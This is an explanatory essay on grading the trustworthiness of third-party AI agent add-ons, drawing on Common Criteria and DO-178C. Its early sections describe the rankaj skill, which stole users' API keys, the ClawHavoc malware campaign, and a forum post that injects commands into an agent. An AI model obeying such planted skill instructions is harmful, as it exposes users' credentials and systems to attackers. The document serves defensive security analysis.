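# Graded assurance levels for third-party agent tools, on the model of Common Criteria and DO-178C

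## Third-party agent tools and the argument for grading them

An AI agent is a language model that can open files, run commands, send messages and call other services on a person's behalf. Much of what it can do comes from add-ons that strangers write and publish on open marketplaces, and users have little information for judging an add-on before they install it. Graded assurance is one possible solution. Assurance means justified confidence that a product does what its maker claims, even if the maker claims little. An independent body would examine each add-on and assign it a tier based on how far the examination supports trusting it.

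Two older standards serve as models. Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products such as firewalls and smart cards, assigns levels by how deeply evaluators examined the product. DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a standard for aircraft software, assigns levels by the harm a failure could cause. Neither had to deal with catalogues as large as today's agent-tool marketplaces. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.6 million listings on SkillsMP and over 64,000 on ClawHub.

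### Agents, hosts and add-ons

The program that runs an agent is called its host. Examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people connect to their email and calendars. The host loads add-ons and controls what they can access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2024), a shared standard for linking agents to outside software, also assigns the host the tasks of handling user consent and enforcing security policy.

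Agent tools are add-ons that take three forms. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reads and follows. A connector is a service that gives the agent functions to call through MCP, such as searching a mailbox. If it runs on the developer's server, the user never has a copy of the code. A plugin, as Anthropic defines it for Claude Code, is a directory of skills, connectors and other components that the host installs as one unit.

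A manifest is the machine-readable file in which a tool's publisher declares its author, version and permissions. Real manifests mostly declare less than this. For a skill, the closest equivalent is a short header at the top of the instruction file. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description in that header, and author and version are optional. A connector announces its "capabilities" to the host, but in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) the word covers protocol features, such as whether the connector offers functions or prompt templates. As a result, as Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, connectors declare their functions' inputs and outputs but not the access they need, so one that advertises file search could also run arbitrary commands.

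### One skill, from upload to action

In early 2026 ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, carried a skill named rankaj that offered weather reports. Two security firms analyzed it, Koi in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) and Antiy CERT in *ClawHavoc*.

To upload the skill to ClawHub, a publisher would have needed only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to Antiy CERT. Installation just copies the skill's folder to where the host looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the copied skill receives no new privileges. It can, however, direct an agent that already has access to the user's command line, files, network and credentials.

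When the host next starts, it adds the name and description of every installed skill to the text the model works from, at roughly 100 tokens (fragments of words) each. The rest of the folder stays on disk. If the user then asks for tomorrow's weather, the agent judges that the skill's description fits, reads the whole instruction file and follows it, opening other files and running scripts as instructed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the same sequence for a skill that fills in PDF forms. There, the agent can run the bundled script without reading it, so it may have no chance to notice anything odd in the code.

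Rankaj's script looked up the weather, but it also read the configuration file where OpenClaw keeps its keys to paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside web address. It could read the file without breaking into anything because it ran as the user, who has permission to read it.

The skill format has an "allowed-tools" field where an author may list the tools a skill uses. Pandey and colleagues explain that in at least one major host, this field switches off the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable, so it loosens control even though it looks like a safeguard. Only 770 of 6,061 listings with a readable header declared anything in the field, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the mismatch between what users approve and what skills then do the "consent gap".

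### Malice, security flaws and honest malfunction

Rankaj is a case of malice, because its author meant to steal. A tool whose author means no harm can still hurt its user through a security flaw that someone else exploits. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that fetches posts from a public forum. An attacker writes a post addressed to agents, the skill retrieves it, and the agent may treat the text as a command. A tool can also malfunction without any attacker, leading the agent to a wrong or needlessly expensive result.

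The most careful count of malicious skills is in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, the team collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and used pattern matching and a language model to narrow them to 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container baited with fake access keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. More than half of the 157 came from a single actor.

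That figure is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the suspects they had not confirmed and found that 93% contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. About 2% were attacks that the test had missed.

Their collection also left out ClawHub, where a much larger campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, began at the end of the same month. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious upload to 27 January and reports that seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January, 354 of them from one account. Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. On a Mac, this meant pasting in a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, rentable malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners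 cannot look inside.

The published counts of this episode differ a good deal:

- Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from ClawHavoc itself. By 16 February it had found 824, on a marketplace that had meanwhile grown to over 10,700.
- Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages on 5 February, but over everything that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including what the operators had already removed. Two of the twelve accounts behind them had uploaded nine in ten.
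- Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at the security firm Snyk, confirmed 76 among 3,984 skills in the same week. They checked by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a risk list from a software-security foundation, attributes all 1,184 skills in Antiy CERT's tally to ClawHavoc, although the tally includes skills that Koi had placed outside the campaign. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's figure of "roughly 20% of the registry", which is harder to defend. By Koi's numbers, the share was about 12% at the start of February and under 8% two weeks later.

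People usually quote 26.1% as the share of skills with security flaws. Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills, collected in December 2025, and found at least one weakness in that share, with a plausible range of 23% to 30%. They acknowledge that they use the word "vulnerability" very broadly. It covers deliberate malware, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended any, because their scanner could not reliably tell these apart. A skill counts if it sends the user's keys to a stranger, but also if its author forgot to fix the version of a software library. So 26.1% is an upper-end estimate of how many skills need further review, and a poor estimate of how many an attacker could exploit.

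The two studies share a first author and drew on the same two marketplaces a month apart, so their figures are especially useful to compare. Liu, Wang and colleagues found patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent in 5.2% of skills, while Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16% as malicious. Most of this thirtyfold gap probably arises because the first study counted code or text that looks hostile, while the second counted behaviour that researchers had observed. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub in the summer of 2026 and found 5.4% malicious or suspicious, close to the higher figure. About a third of the listings with any threat signal were hacking tools openly published as such.

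There is no marketplace-wide figure for how often non-malicious skills malfunction. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same tasks under the same conditions and changed only the skill. They traced 307 failures to skills this way. In 125 of them, the agent failed a task that it could complete with no skill or with a similar one. In the other 182, it completed the task but used more than twice the computation or running time. Irrelevant skills were rarely the cause. In 86 of the 125 cases where the agent failed the task, a skill that seemed to suit the task led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out.

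The team went looking for failures, so its count of 307 does not show how common they are. SkillsBench, one of the test suites the team used, gives a better hint. Hand-picked skills raised the average success rate there but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 public skills, but this is not a failure rate, because a heading that repeats the skill's name counts as a defect.

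Nearly all of these studies count listings rather than people harmed, and the two counts can differ widely. OWASP reports that at the height of the ClawHub infection, five of the seven most-downloaded skills were malware. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still online with 14,285 downloads between them, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

### Five premises

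Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit anything else thoroughly. Few people can do such an audit once, let alone for every tool and update. Some marketplaces scan uploads automatically or attach review labels. With graded assurance, users would also know how much checking a label is based on, and for what purpose the checking was done.

The argument for grading tools, rather than setting a single pass mark, starts with how much the tools differ. Pandey and colleagues scored each listing from zero to ten for exposure, meaning how severe the consequences could be, given what the tool can access. Almost half scored zero, and these were items such as style guides and reference material. A quarter scored seven or more, and most of the listings in the top two exposure bands showed no sign of malice. Applying the same check to every tool would mean spending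 too much effort on the style guides or too little on the tools that can run commands and read passwords.

The next step in the argument is that an issuer, the body that grants the label, could sort tools into tiers, and that users who relied on the tiers would suffer less harm. The argument depends on five premises.

1. **The thing certified can be bounded and held fixed.** An evaluator has to be able to state exactly which files, versions, settings and outside services the certificate covers, and the user has to end up running that same thing. For a skill this includes the text of the instructions as well as the code. For a connector it may include a server that only the developer controls.

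2. **A tier can state a promise that users can act on.** The label has to bear on a decision, such as whether to install a tool, whether to let it near a password, or whether to let it run unattended. That requires the issuer to specify which harms the promise covers. A tool that contains no malware may still have a security flaw, and a secure tool may still give wrong answers.

3. **Evidence for the promise can be had at a bearable cost from someone trustworthy.** Somebody competent must examine the tool, that person's judgment must not bend to whoever pays, and the bill must be one that a publisher, marketplace, host or user will accept. Many skills are free and may be the work of an afternoon.

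4. **The label stays informative when publishers try to game it.** The ClawHavoc publishers padded their skills with 500 to 700 lines of plausible documentation, and later uploads included fake security scanners. People who go to that trouble would also try to obtain a respected tier. Honest publishers would have reasons of their own to aim at the test and neglect what the test stands for.

5. **Higher grades go with fewer or milder failures.** This one is about outcomes. An issuer could define its subject exactly, write clear promises, check them honestly and keep cheats out, and the tools in its top tier might still fail as often and as badly as the rest. Only a record of what happens to graded tools in use can settle it, and the comparison has to allow for the fact that the tools which attract the closest scrutiny may also be the ones that can do the most damage.

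## Common Criteria: levels that grade the depth of scrutiny

Under Common Criteria, a vendor states what its product protects and against whom, and a laboratory checks that statement to a depth the vendor chose in advance. The usual scale for that depth runs from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. The level grades only the checking, though buyers easily mistake it for a security rating.

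### A chip goes through an evaluation

STMicroelectronics makes a microcontroller, the ST31R480, for bank, identity and transport cards. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists two certificates from 2026 involving this chip. One covers the chip with a software library for generating random numbers, and the other covers a cryptographic library, NesLib 6.11.3, running on the chip. A card maker whose software calls NesLib needs the second certificate, because the first does not cover that library.

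The target of evaluation is the exact thing the laboratory examines. According to the general part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), it can be a whole product, part of one, or several together, and the vendor has to define its boundary clearly. The laboratory does not examine anything outside that boundary. If a product offers customers settings that would break its security claims, the guidance for the evaluated version has to rule them out. Public catalogues often list the product's name rather than the target, so a listing does not show that anyone examined the whole product.

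The vendor writes a document called the security target, which starts with the assets, the threats and any assumptions. For a card chip, the assets include secret keys. An attacker might probe the circuits, infer a key from the chip's power consumption, or disturb the chip with a laser so that it skips a check. The vendor then divides the defence between the chip and its surroundings. The chip might have to detect the laser, while the factory that loads the keys has to keep its premises secure.

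The laboratory checks only the part of the security that the chip itself provides. Under Common Criteria, evaluators assume that the chip's surroundings match the description in the security target. They check whether the defences would counter the listed threats, but not whether the vendor listed the right ones.

Next, the vendor translates the defences into standard wording from two catalogues:

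- **Functional requirements** describe what the product must do, such as encrypting data with a particular algorithm or refusing commands from an unknown reader.
- **Assurance requirements** describe what the developer must document and what the evaluator must do with it. An EAL is a ready-made bundle of these.

An EAL therefore contains no security functions at all. The vendor chooses those separately.

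The vendor then usually hires an accredited laboratory, which first checks whether the requirements in the security target would counter the stated threats. If they would not, the product cannot pass, however well it is built. Otherwise, the laboratory uses design documents, test results and samples of the product to check each assurance requirement. The product passes only if it meets all of them.

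Finally, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In most countries, this body has been a government agency that runs a national scheme. ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) distinguishes evaluators, who audit or test, from certifiers, who issue certificates. Common Criteria does not set rules for the certifier's review, but it recommends working within a scheme because many of its criteria require expert judgement and experts sometimes disagree.

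Even after an evaluation, Common Criteria advises the buyer to check that the threats in the security target match their own, that the operating environment can meet the stated conditions, and that whoever installs the product follows the guidance. If any of these checks fails, the buyer cannot rely on the evaluation result.

### What each level adds

The seven levels appear in CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the part of the standard that collects ready-made packages. Each level includes the requirements of the one below or replaces them with stricter ones. "Semi-formal" here means a notation with fixed rules, such as a structured diagram, and "formal" means mathematics precise enough for proofs. The last column gives the grade of attack testing on its own scale, AVA_VAN.

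| Level | What it adds | Attack testing |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a basic specification, a check of the user guidance, and a search of public sources for known weaknesses. The developer need not help. | AVA_VAN.1 |
| EAL2 | A full security target that starts from threats, a basic design description, the developer's own test results with a sample repeated by the evaluator, and secure delivery procedures. | AVA_VAN.2 |
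| EAL3 | A fuller design description, more complete test coverage, and security controls where the developer works. | AVA_VAN.2 |
| EAL4 | A design description down to individual modules, source code or its hardware equivalent, and automated control of versions. | AVA_VAN.3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions, a well-structured interior that is easier to analyse, and tests at module level. | AVA_VAN.4 |
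| EAL6 | A formal model of security policies, a complete mapping from design to code, and a simpler, layered structure. | AVA_VAN.5 |
| EAL7 | A formal presentation of the high-level design, tests down to the code itself, and independent confirmation of all the developer's test results. | AVA_VAN.5 |

The lower levels suit products that already exist. EAL2 should demand no more of a developer than good commercial practice, and CCMB describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to make economic sense for an existing product line. A developer aiming for EAL5 or above would probably design the product with the evaluation in mind. EAL7 is practical only for products whose security function is narrow enough for full mathematical analysis.

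A higher level does not always require tougher attack tests. EAL3 requires better evidence about design and development than EAL2, but the evaluator simulates an equally capable attacker at both levels. The simulated attacker is also equally capable at EAL6 and EAL7.

The descriptions of the levels can also understate the work required. CCMB's description of EAL6 mentions a formal model of "select" security policies, but ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025) says that under the 2022 edition the model must cover all of the target's security functions, unless the evaluation grades different parts of the product separately. The official Common Criteria portal makes the latest list of corrections mandatory, so the 2022 text alone is not enough to apply the levels. ISO, which publishes the same standard under its own number, issued a new edition of this part in April 2026, according to its *Information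 security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

### The attacker's skill has its own scale

AVA_VAN is the standard's code for vulnerability analysis, the stage where evaluators try to break the product. Its five grades set how systematically evaluators search for weaknesses and how capable an attacker they imitate. Evaluators score each possible attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take, so a higher score means a more difficult attack.

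*Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, gives the general bands. A product's rating depends on the lowest score among the attacks that work against it, because the product is only as strong as the easiest of them.

| Score of the easiest working attack | Attacker who could carry it out | Strongest attacker the product resists | Grade it can reach |
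|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose the easiest way to break a file-encryption program scores 16 points. The program can pass at AVA_VAN.3, because an enhanced-basic attacker could not carry out the attack. The same program would fail at AVA_VAN.4, where it claims to withstand a stronger attacker.

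A certified product can therefore have a weakness that the evaluators know about. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), laboratories need not test attacks beyond the claimed attacker's reach, and they classify the weaknesses those attacks would exploit as "residual". They tend to ignore attacks two or more steps above the claim. This is sensible when buyers know which attacker the vendor had in mind, but they cannot always tell this from the EAL alone.

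AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker but use different evidence. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator works from the security target, the guidance, the product and public information. AVA_VAN.2 adds the design and the security architecture. AVA_VAN.3 adds part of the source code, and the two highest grades include all of it. ETSI warns that attacks spread and become easier over time, so a product that once resisted a high-grade attacker may later resist only a basic one.

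Smart cards have separate scoring guidance because attacks on them often involve laboratory equipment and physical access to the chip. The EU's scheme adopted a new version in December 2025.

### Same level, different claims

An EAL4 certificate means that a laboratory did the work EAL4 prescribes and found that a particular target, in a particular configuration and setting, meets its stated functional requirements. Raising the level to EAL5 would give more reason to believe this finding, but it would not add a security function or a new threat to the list of threats.

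Comparing two products shows how much the claim matters. According to atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate*, Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1, a program that securely deletes chosen files, holds a certificate at EAL2 with AVA_VAN.2. Suppose a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual computers on one machine, earns the same grades, and its vendor claims that someone who controls one virtual computer cannot read another's memory.

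The evaluators would do the same kinds of work on both products and imitate an equally skilled attacker. But the eraser's certificate would be evidence that deleted files are beyond recovery, and the hypervisor's that a company can safely host two rival customers on one machine, so it would make no sense to rank the two as equally secure. Even two hypervisors at EAL2 could differ in what their certificates cover, if one vendor left attacks from neighbouring virtual computers out of its security target. Vendors have an incentive to choose a scope that is easy to pass.

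Common Criteria uses electronic passports as an example of one product with two access controls for different security problems. With Basic Access Control, a reader derives a key from details printed inside the passport, so a stranger cannot simply read the chip through a closed cover. Extended Access Control protects fingerprints by requiring the reader to first prove that it is authorized to read them.

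Germany's cybersecurity agency wrote separate requirements for the two, both starting from EAL4. For the basic control it kept AVA_VAN.3, the attack testing that comes with EAL4, because the printed details are too easy to guess for the control to resist a stronger attacker. For the extended control it raised the testing to AVA_VAN.5. Vendors may write "EAL4+" for either. The plus sign means the evaluation included something beyond the standard package, but only the full list of requirements shows whether the addition was tougher attack testing or just better paperwork.

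Blancco's certificate also adds ALC_FLR.2, which covers the developer's procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them. CCMB notes that evaluations often add requirements from the ALC_FLR family because none of the seven levels includes any. A product could therefore reach EAL7 without its developer showing a process for fixing flaws.

The level still carries some information about security. According to Common Criteria, a product that meets its assurance requirements is less likely to contain exploitable weaknesses. Someone choosing between two products with the same claims, settings and attacker has good reason to prefer the one at the higher level. But vendors who write their own security targets seldom make identical claims.

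### Profiles make the claims comparable

One remedy is a protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or passport chips. A government, an industry group or a group of buyers can write it before any particular product comes up for evaluation. It states the threats, the functions every such product must have, and the assurance requirements. A vendor then bases its security target on the profile, so buyers can compare products against the same claims.

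How closely the vendor must follow the profile depends on the kind of conformance it demands:

- Under **demonstrable** conformance, the vendor may solve the profile's security problem in a different way if it can show that the solution is at least as good.
- **Strict** conformance requires everything in the profile but lets the vendor add to it.
- **Exact** conformance also forbids additions, apart from options that the profile itself offers. The vendor cannot raise the level to make its product stand out.

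The United States went furthest in this direction. The National Security Agency runs the American scheme through the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). From about 2009, NIAP began to phase out vendors' choice of claims and levels, and eventually required exact conformance with an approved profile.

It had two main complaints about levels. The results were hard to compare, because vendors wrote different claims and laboratories interpreted general instructions differently. Evaluations at EAL4 were also slow and required a lot of documentation, so a vendor might already be selling a newer version by the time the certificate arrived. Instead of a general instruction to analyse a function, a profile can specify tests of it that different laboratories can repeat. The 2022 edition built both exact conformance and such product-specific tests into the standard.

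American profiles commonly stop at AVA_VAN.1, a depth of scrutiny far below what European buyers expect of a bank card. A profile that prescribes exactly what every laboratory must do can also leave an expert less room to follow up a suspicion. Giving up this depth may be reasonable for office software and network equipment, where buyers need to compare many similar products, but it is a poor choice for a chip that thieves can take to a laboratory.

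Someone also has to write the profiles and keep them current. Japan's national scheme reports in IPA's *CC/CEM* that delays in updating international profiles to the 2022 standard made it difficult to give vendors enough time before the agreed deadline. The vendor of a new type of product has to wait until somebody writes a profile for it, or use a scheme that still accepts the vendor's own security target.

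### Recognition across borders, and the European scheme

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept one another's certificates, which saves vendors much of the cost of a separate evaluation in each country. The arrangement once covered levels up to EAL4. Since its 2014 revision, it has covered certificates up to EAL2, with or without added flaw-fixing procedures, and certificates based on profiles that the member countries developed together, which can draw on requirements up to EAL4. A chip with an EAL6 certificate therefore gets automatic recognition only for the work that EAL2 requires, though a foreign buyer may choose to trust the rest.

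European countries had a closer agreement among themselves, SOG-IS, which recognised much higher levels for smart cards and similar hardware. The EU has since turned it into a common scheme, EUCC. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes EUCC as voluntary and traces it to the SOG-IS method that 17 member states already used. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, the European Commission published the regulation in January 2024 and the scheme went live on 27 February 2025.

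EUCC has now replaced the national schemes. As of March 2026, those schemes are no longer allowed to issue new certificates, according to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, a company that issues certificates itself. EUCC is therefore the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition inside the EU. Accredited private companies such as atsec can also now act as certification bodies alongside government agencies.

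ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* lists 99 certificates. Many cover card chips, passports and security modules for computers, and others cover network switches, routers and a gateway for smart electricity meters. Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products* reports older ENISA figures of about 350 Common Criteria certificates a year. At that rate, certifying each of the more than 64,000 listings on ClawHub once would take over 180 years.

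The Commission is trying to make certification faster. A December 2025 amendment changed the rules for certifying a series of related products and for keeping a certificate current after changes. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which aims to speed up the adoption and upkeep of certification schemes (Viou, 2026, *EUCC*).

EUCC also changes the label buyers see. Its certificates carry one of two European levels, "substantial" or "high", based on the attacker scale rather than the EAL. In ETSI's mapping, AVA_VAN.1 and 2 correspond to substantial, and AVA_VAN.3 and above to high. Blancco's file eraser is rated substantial. A buyer can now tell from the level roughly how capable an attacker the evaluators had in mind, but not which functions they tested.

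ENISA bases the choice between the two levels on the risk of the product's intended use, meaning how likely an incident is and how much damage it would do. The possible harm therefore influences how strong an attacker the product must withstand, but the EAL scale itself does not measure harm.

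## DO-178C: levels set by the harm a failure could cause

Before anyone judges a program's code, aviation engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if the program failed. The worst possible outcome sets the program's level, from A for software whose failure could bring the aircraft down to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. The level determines how much the developer must do to find and remove mistakes.

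RTCA, an American standards body, wrote DO-178C with its European counterpart EUROCAE and approved it in December 2011. EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognizes the standard in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A manufacturer may use another method to show that its software meets the airworthiness rules, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to satisfy every objective for the software's level. The regulator then approves the aircraft, engine or piece of equipment that contains the software, whereas Common Criteria can lead to a certificate for the software alone.

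### How a function gets its level

Engineers set the level through a system safety assessment, which the Federal Register (2024) defines as a structured process for identifying the risks in an aircraft's systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. They start with a function the aircraft must perform, such as warning the pilots of a stall. They then consider how that function could fail (the warning might never sound, or might sound when there is no stall) and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people aboard.

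One fault can affect several functions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) mentions a brake-line failure that also affects the ground spoilers, the wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing. Engineers should also consider ground crew, because a door that moves unexpectedly could injure them. Some classifications depend on how quickly pilots would react, and since 2024 the guidance has put more emphasis on documenting those reaction times.

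| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, a crew too strained to fly properly, or serious or fatal injuries to some passengers | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload, perhaps with minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
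| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, for example that the code does what its requirements describe, but the developer chooses how to achieve it. The number of objectives rises most steeply between Levels D and C, and Level A has only nine more than Level C. The number that require independent checking rises from five at Level C to 30 at Level A. "Independent" here means only that the person who checks an item did not write it. Both people may work for the manufacturer, so the separation is weaker than in Common Criteria, where an accredited laboratory does the checking.

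Regulators also limit how often failures may happen in the aircraft's systems as a whole. On average, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a major one less than once in 100,000. Engineers can estimate such rates for parts that wear out, such as pumps and valves, but software fails because somebody made a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake. By the late 1970s it was clear that the usual statistics could not predict such failures, and nobody can test a program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore requires disciplined development, and a Level A program comes with no promised failure rate.

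The level also depends on where the software runs. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, Level D may be enough on a small drone even for a system that could cause a loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure could call for Level A. A manufacturer reusing old software must check whether its level is high enough for the new installation and, if it isn't, upgrade the development work. This would matter for agent tools too, because a skill that edits files could be used on holiday photos or on a company's accounts.

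Designers can sometimes avoid Level A by adding a backup. If two independently developed parts would both have to fail before the aircraft was lost, ARP4754A, a companion guideline, allows the manufacturer to develop both to Level B.

### Every line of code needs a reason

Suppose aviation engineers had to build the part of an agent host that decides whether a tool may act. They might start with a high-level requirement that unsigned tools may never run and that a signed tool may change something only with the user's approval. They would refine this into a low-level requirement precise enough to program from: allow the action if the tool is signed and the action is either read-only or approved. A programmer would write the code, and a tester would write tests from the requirements.

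Traceability means that the developer documents the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. Each requirement must lead to code that implements it and tests that check it, and each piece of code must lead back to a requirement that justifies it. If code has no such requirement, the developer removes it or adds the missing requirement. Some requirements arise from design choices rather than from anything the aircraft needs, and the developer must pass these to the safety engineers in case they create a new hazard.

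The upward check might have exposed rankaj, the weather skill that stole keys, since a weather report doesn't require reading the file where a user keeps their keys. But the developer writes both the requirements and the links, so rankaj's developer could have added a harmless-looking requirement to "load the user's settings" and linked the code to it.

Higher levels require deeper tracing. At Level A, the developer must also account for machine instructions that the compiler, which translates source code for the processor, added on its own. At Level D, the tests can depend less on the program's internal structure, and the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design data.

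### Measuring what the tests have missed

Once the tests exist, the developer measures how much of the code they exercised. This is called structural coverage, and the standard for it rises with the level:

- **Level C** requires statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every statement in the program at least once.
- **Level B** adds decision coverage. Every decision has to come out both true and false at some point.
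- **Level A** adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The developer must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

The host's rule, "allow if signed and (read-only or approved)", is one decision with three conditions. Two tests achieve decision coverage: an action with all three properties, which the host should allow, and an action with none, which it should refuse. But code that mistakenly implemented only "allow if signed" would also pass both tests.

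MC/DC takes four tests:

| Test | Signed | Read-only | Approved | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | allow |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | allow |
| 3 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 4 | no | yes | no | refuse |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the signature and give different results, so the signature affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for "read-only", and tests 2 and 3 for "approved". The forgetful programmer's version now fails test 3 because it allows an action it should refuse.

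The developer needs at least four tests. "Read-only" can change the result only when the tool is signed and the action is not approved, so tests 1 and 3 are both needed. "Approved" needs tests 2 and 3 for the same reason. Those three tests all use a signed tool, so a fourth must use an unsigned one. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. For 20 conditions, that could be as few as 21 tests, whereas trying every combination would take over a million.

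Tests with full coverage can still miss a serious bug. If the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "allow if (signed and read-only) or approved", the code still gives the correct result in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code as well. Yet this code would run an unsigned tool whenever the user clicked "approve". Replacing test 4 with an unsigned, approved action that is not read-only would catch the mistake, but the new set would miss a different one, "read-only or (signed and approved)", which lets unsigned tools read anything.

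A tester working from the requirement that unsigned tools may never run would probably try both cases. DO-178C therefore requires testers to derive tests from the requirements and use coverage only to find what those tests missed. Coverage also cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of, such as whether the publisher's signature has since been revoked.

### Checking the checkers

The programs that developers use to write and test aircraft software can also have bugs. A companion standard, DO-330, covers these development tools, which are unrelated to agent tools. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing software, a tool needs qualification when a developer uses it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output.

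How strict the qualification is depends on what the tool's own error could let through. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* sets out the levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mistake into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a mistake, when the developer has also used the tool's result to skip or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
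| Miss a mistake in the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates code for a Level A system falls in the top row, because its mistakes would end up in the aircraft's software. LDRA's own testing suite falls in the bottom row and needs only TQL-5, even for Level A software. A tool in the middle row may be no more likely to miss an error than one in the bottom row, but the developer has dropped another check that could have caught it.

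The same distinction would apply to the scanners that marketplaces run on uploaded skills. A scanner needs much stronger evidence behind it if the marketplace publishes whatever it passes than if a person also reviews every skill and can catch what it misses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), likewise says that AI-based tools in aviation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but that otherwise the qualification should match the risk.

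According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*, any field, not just aviation, can adopt DO-330 by writing its own criteria for which tools need which level.

### Sharing a computer

Modern aircraft run many programs on the same computer. Without protection between them, a fault in the maintenance logging program could overwrite the flight controls' memory, so every program on the machine would have to meet the assurance level of the most critical one.

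Partitioning avoids that expense. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory and its own share of processor time, and restricts which devices it can use. If a Level D program gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own share of processor time. The software that enforces the separation must meet at least the level of the most critical program it protects, and the developer has to show that the separation holds.

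Partitioning does not make a program's output correct. If a Level A program uses data from a Level D program, engineers still have to consider what happens when the data are wrong.

Agent hosts could borrow part of this idea by running a skill's scripts in a restricted environment, where they cannot reach the user's keys. Rankaj's script had no such restriction. The skill's written instructions are harder to contain, because the model has to read them in the same stretch of text as the user's requests, and nothing separates the two the way an operating system separates areas of memory.

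### Who approves the work

A Level A project produces far more evidence than a regulator could read, so the FAA has manufacturers submit a small set of documents and keep the rest available on request. The set includes a plan at the start and, at the end, a summary of what the developer did. Officials may also review the project at several stages, or choose not to take part in the reviews.

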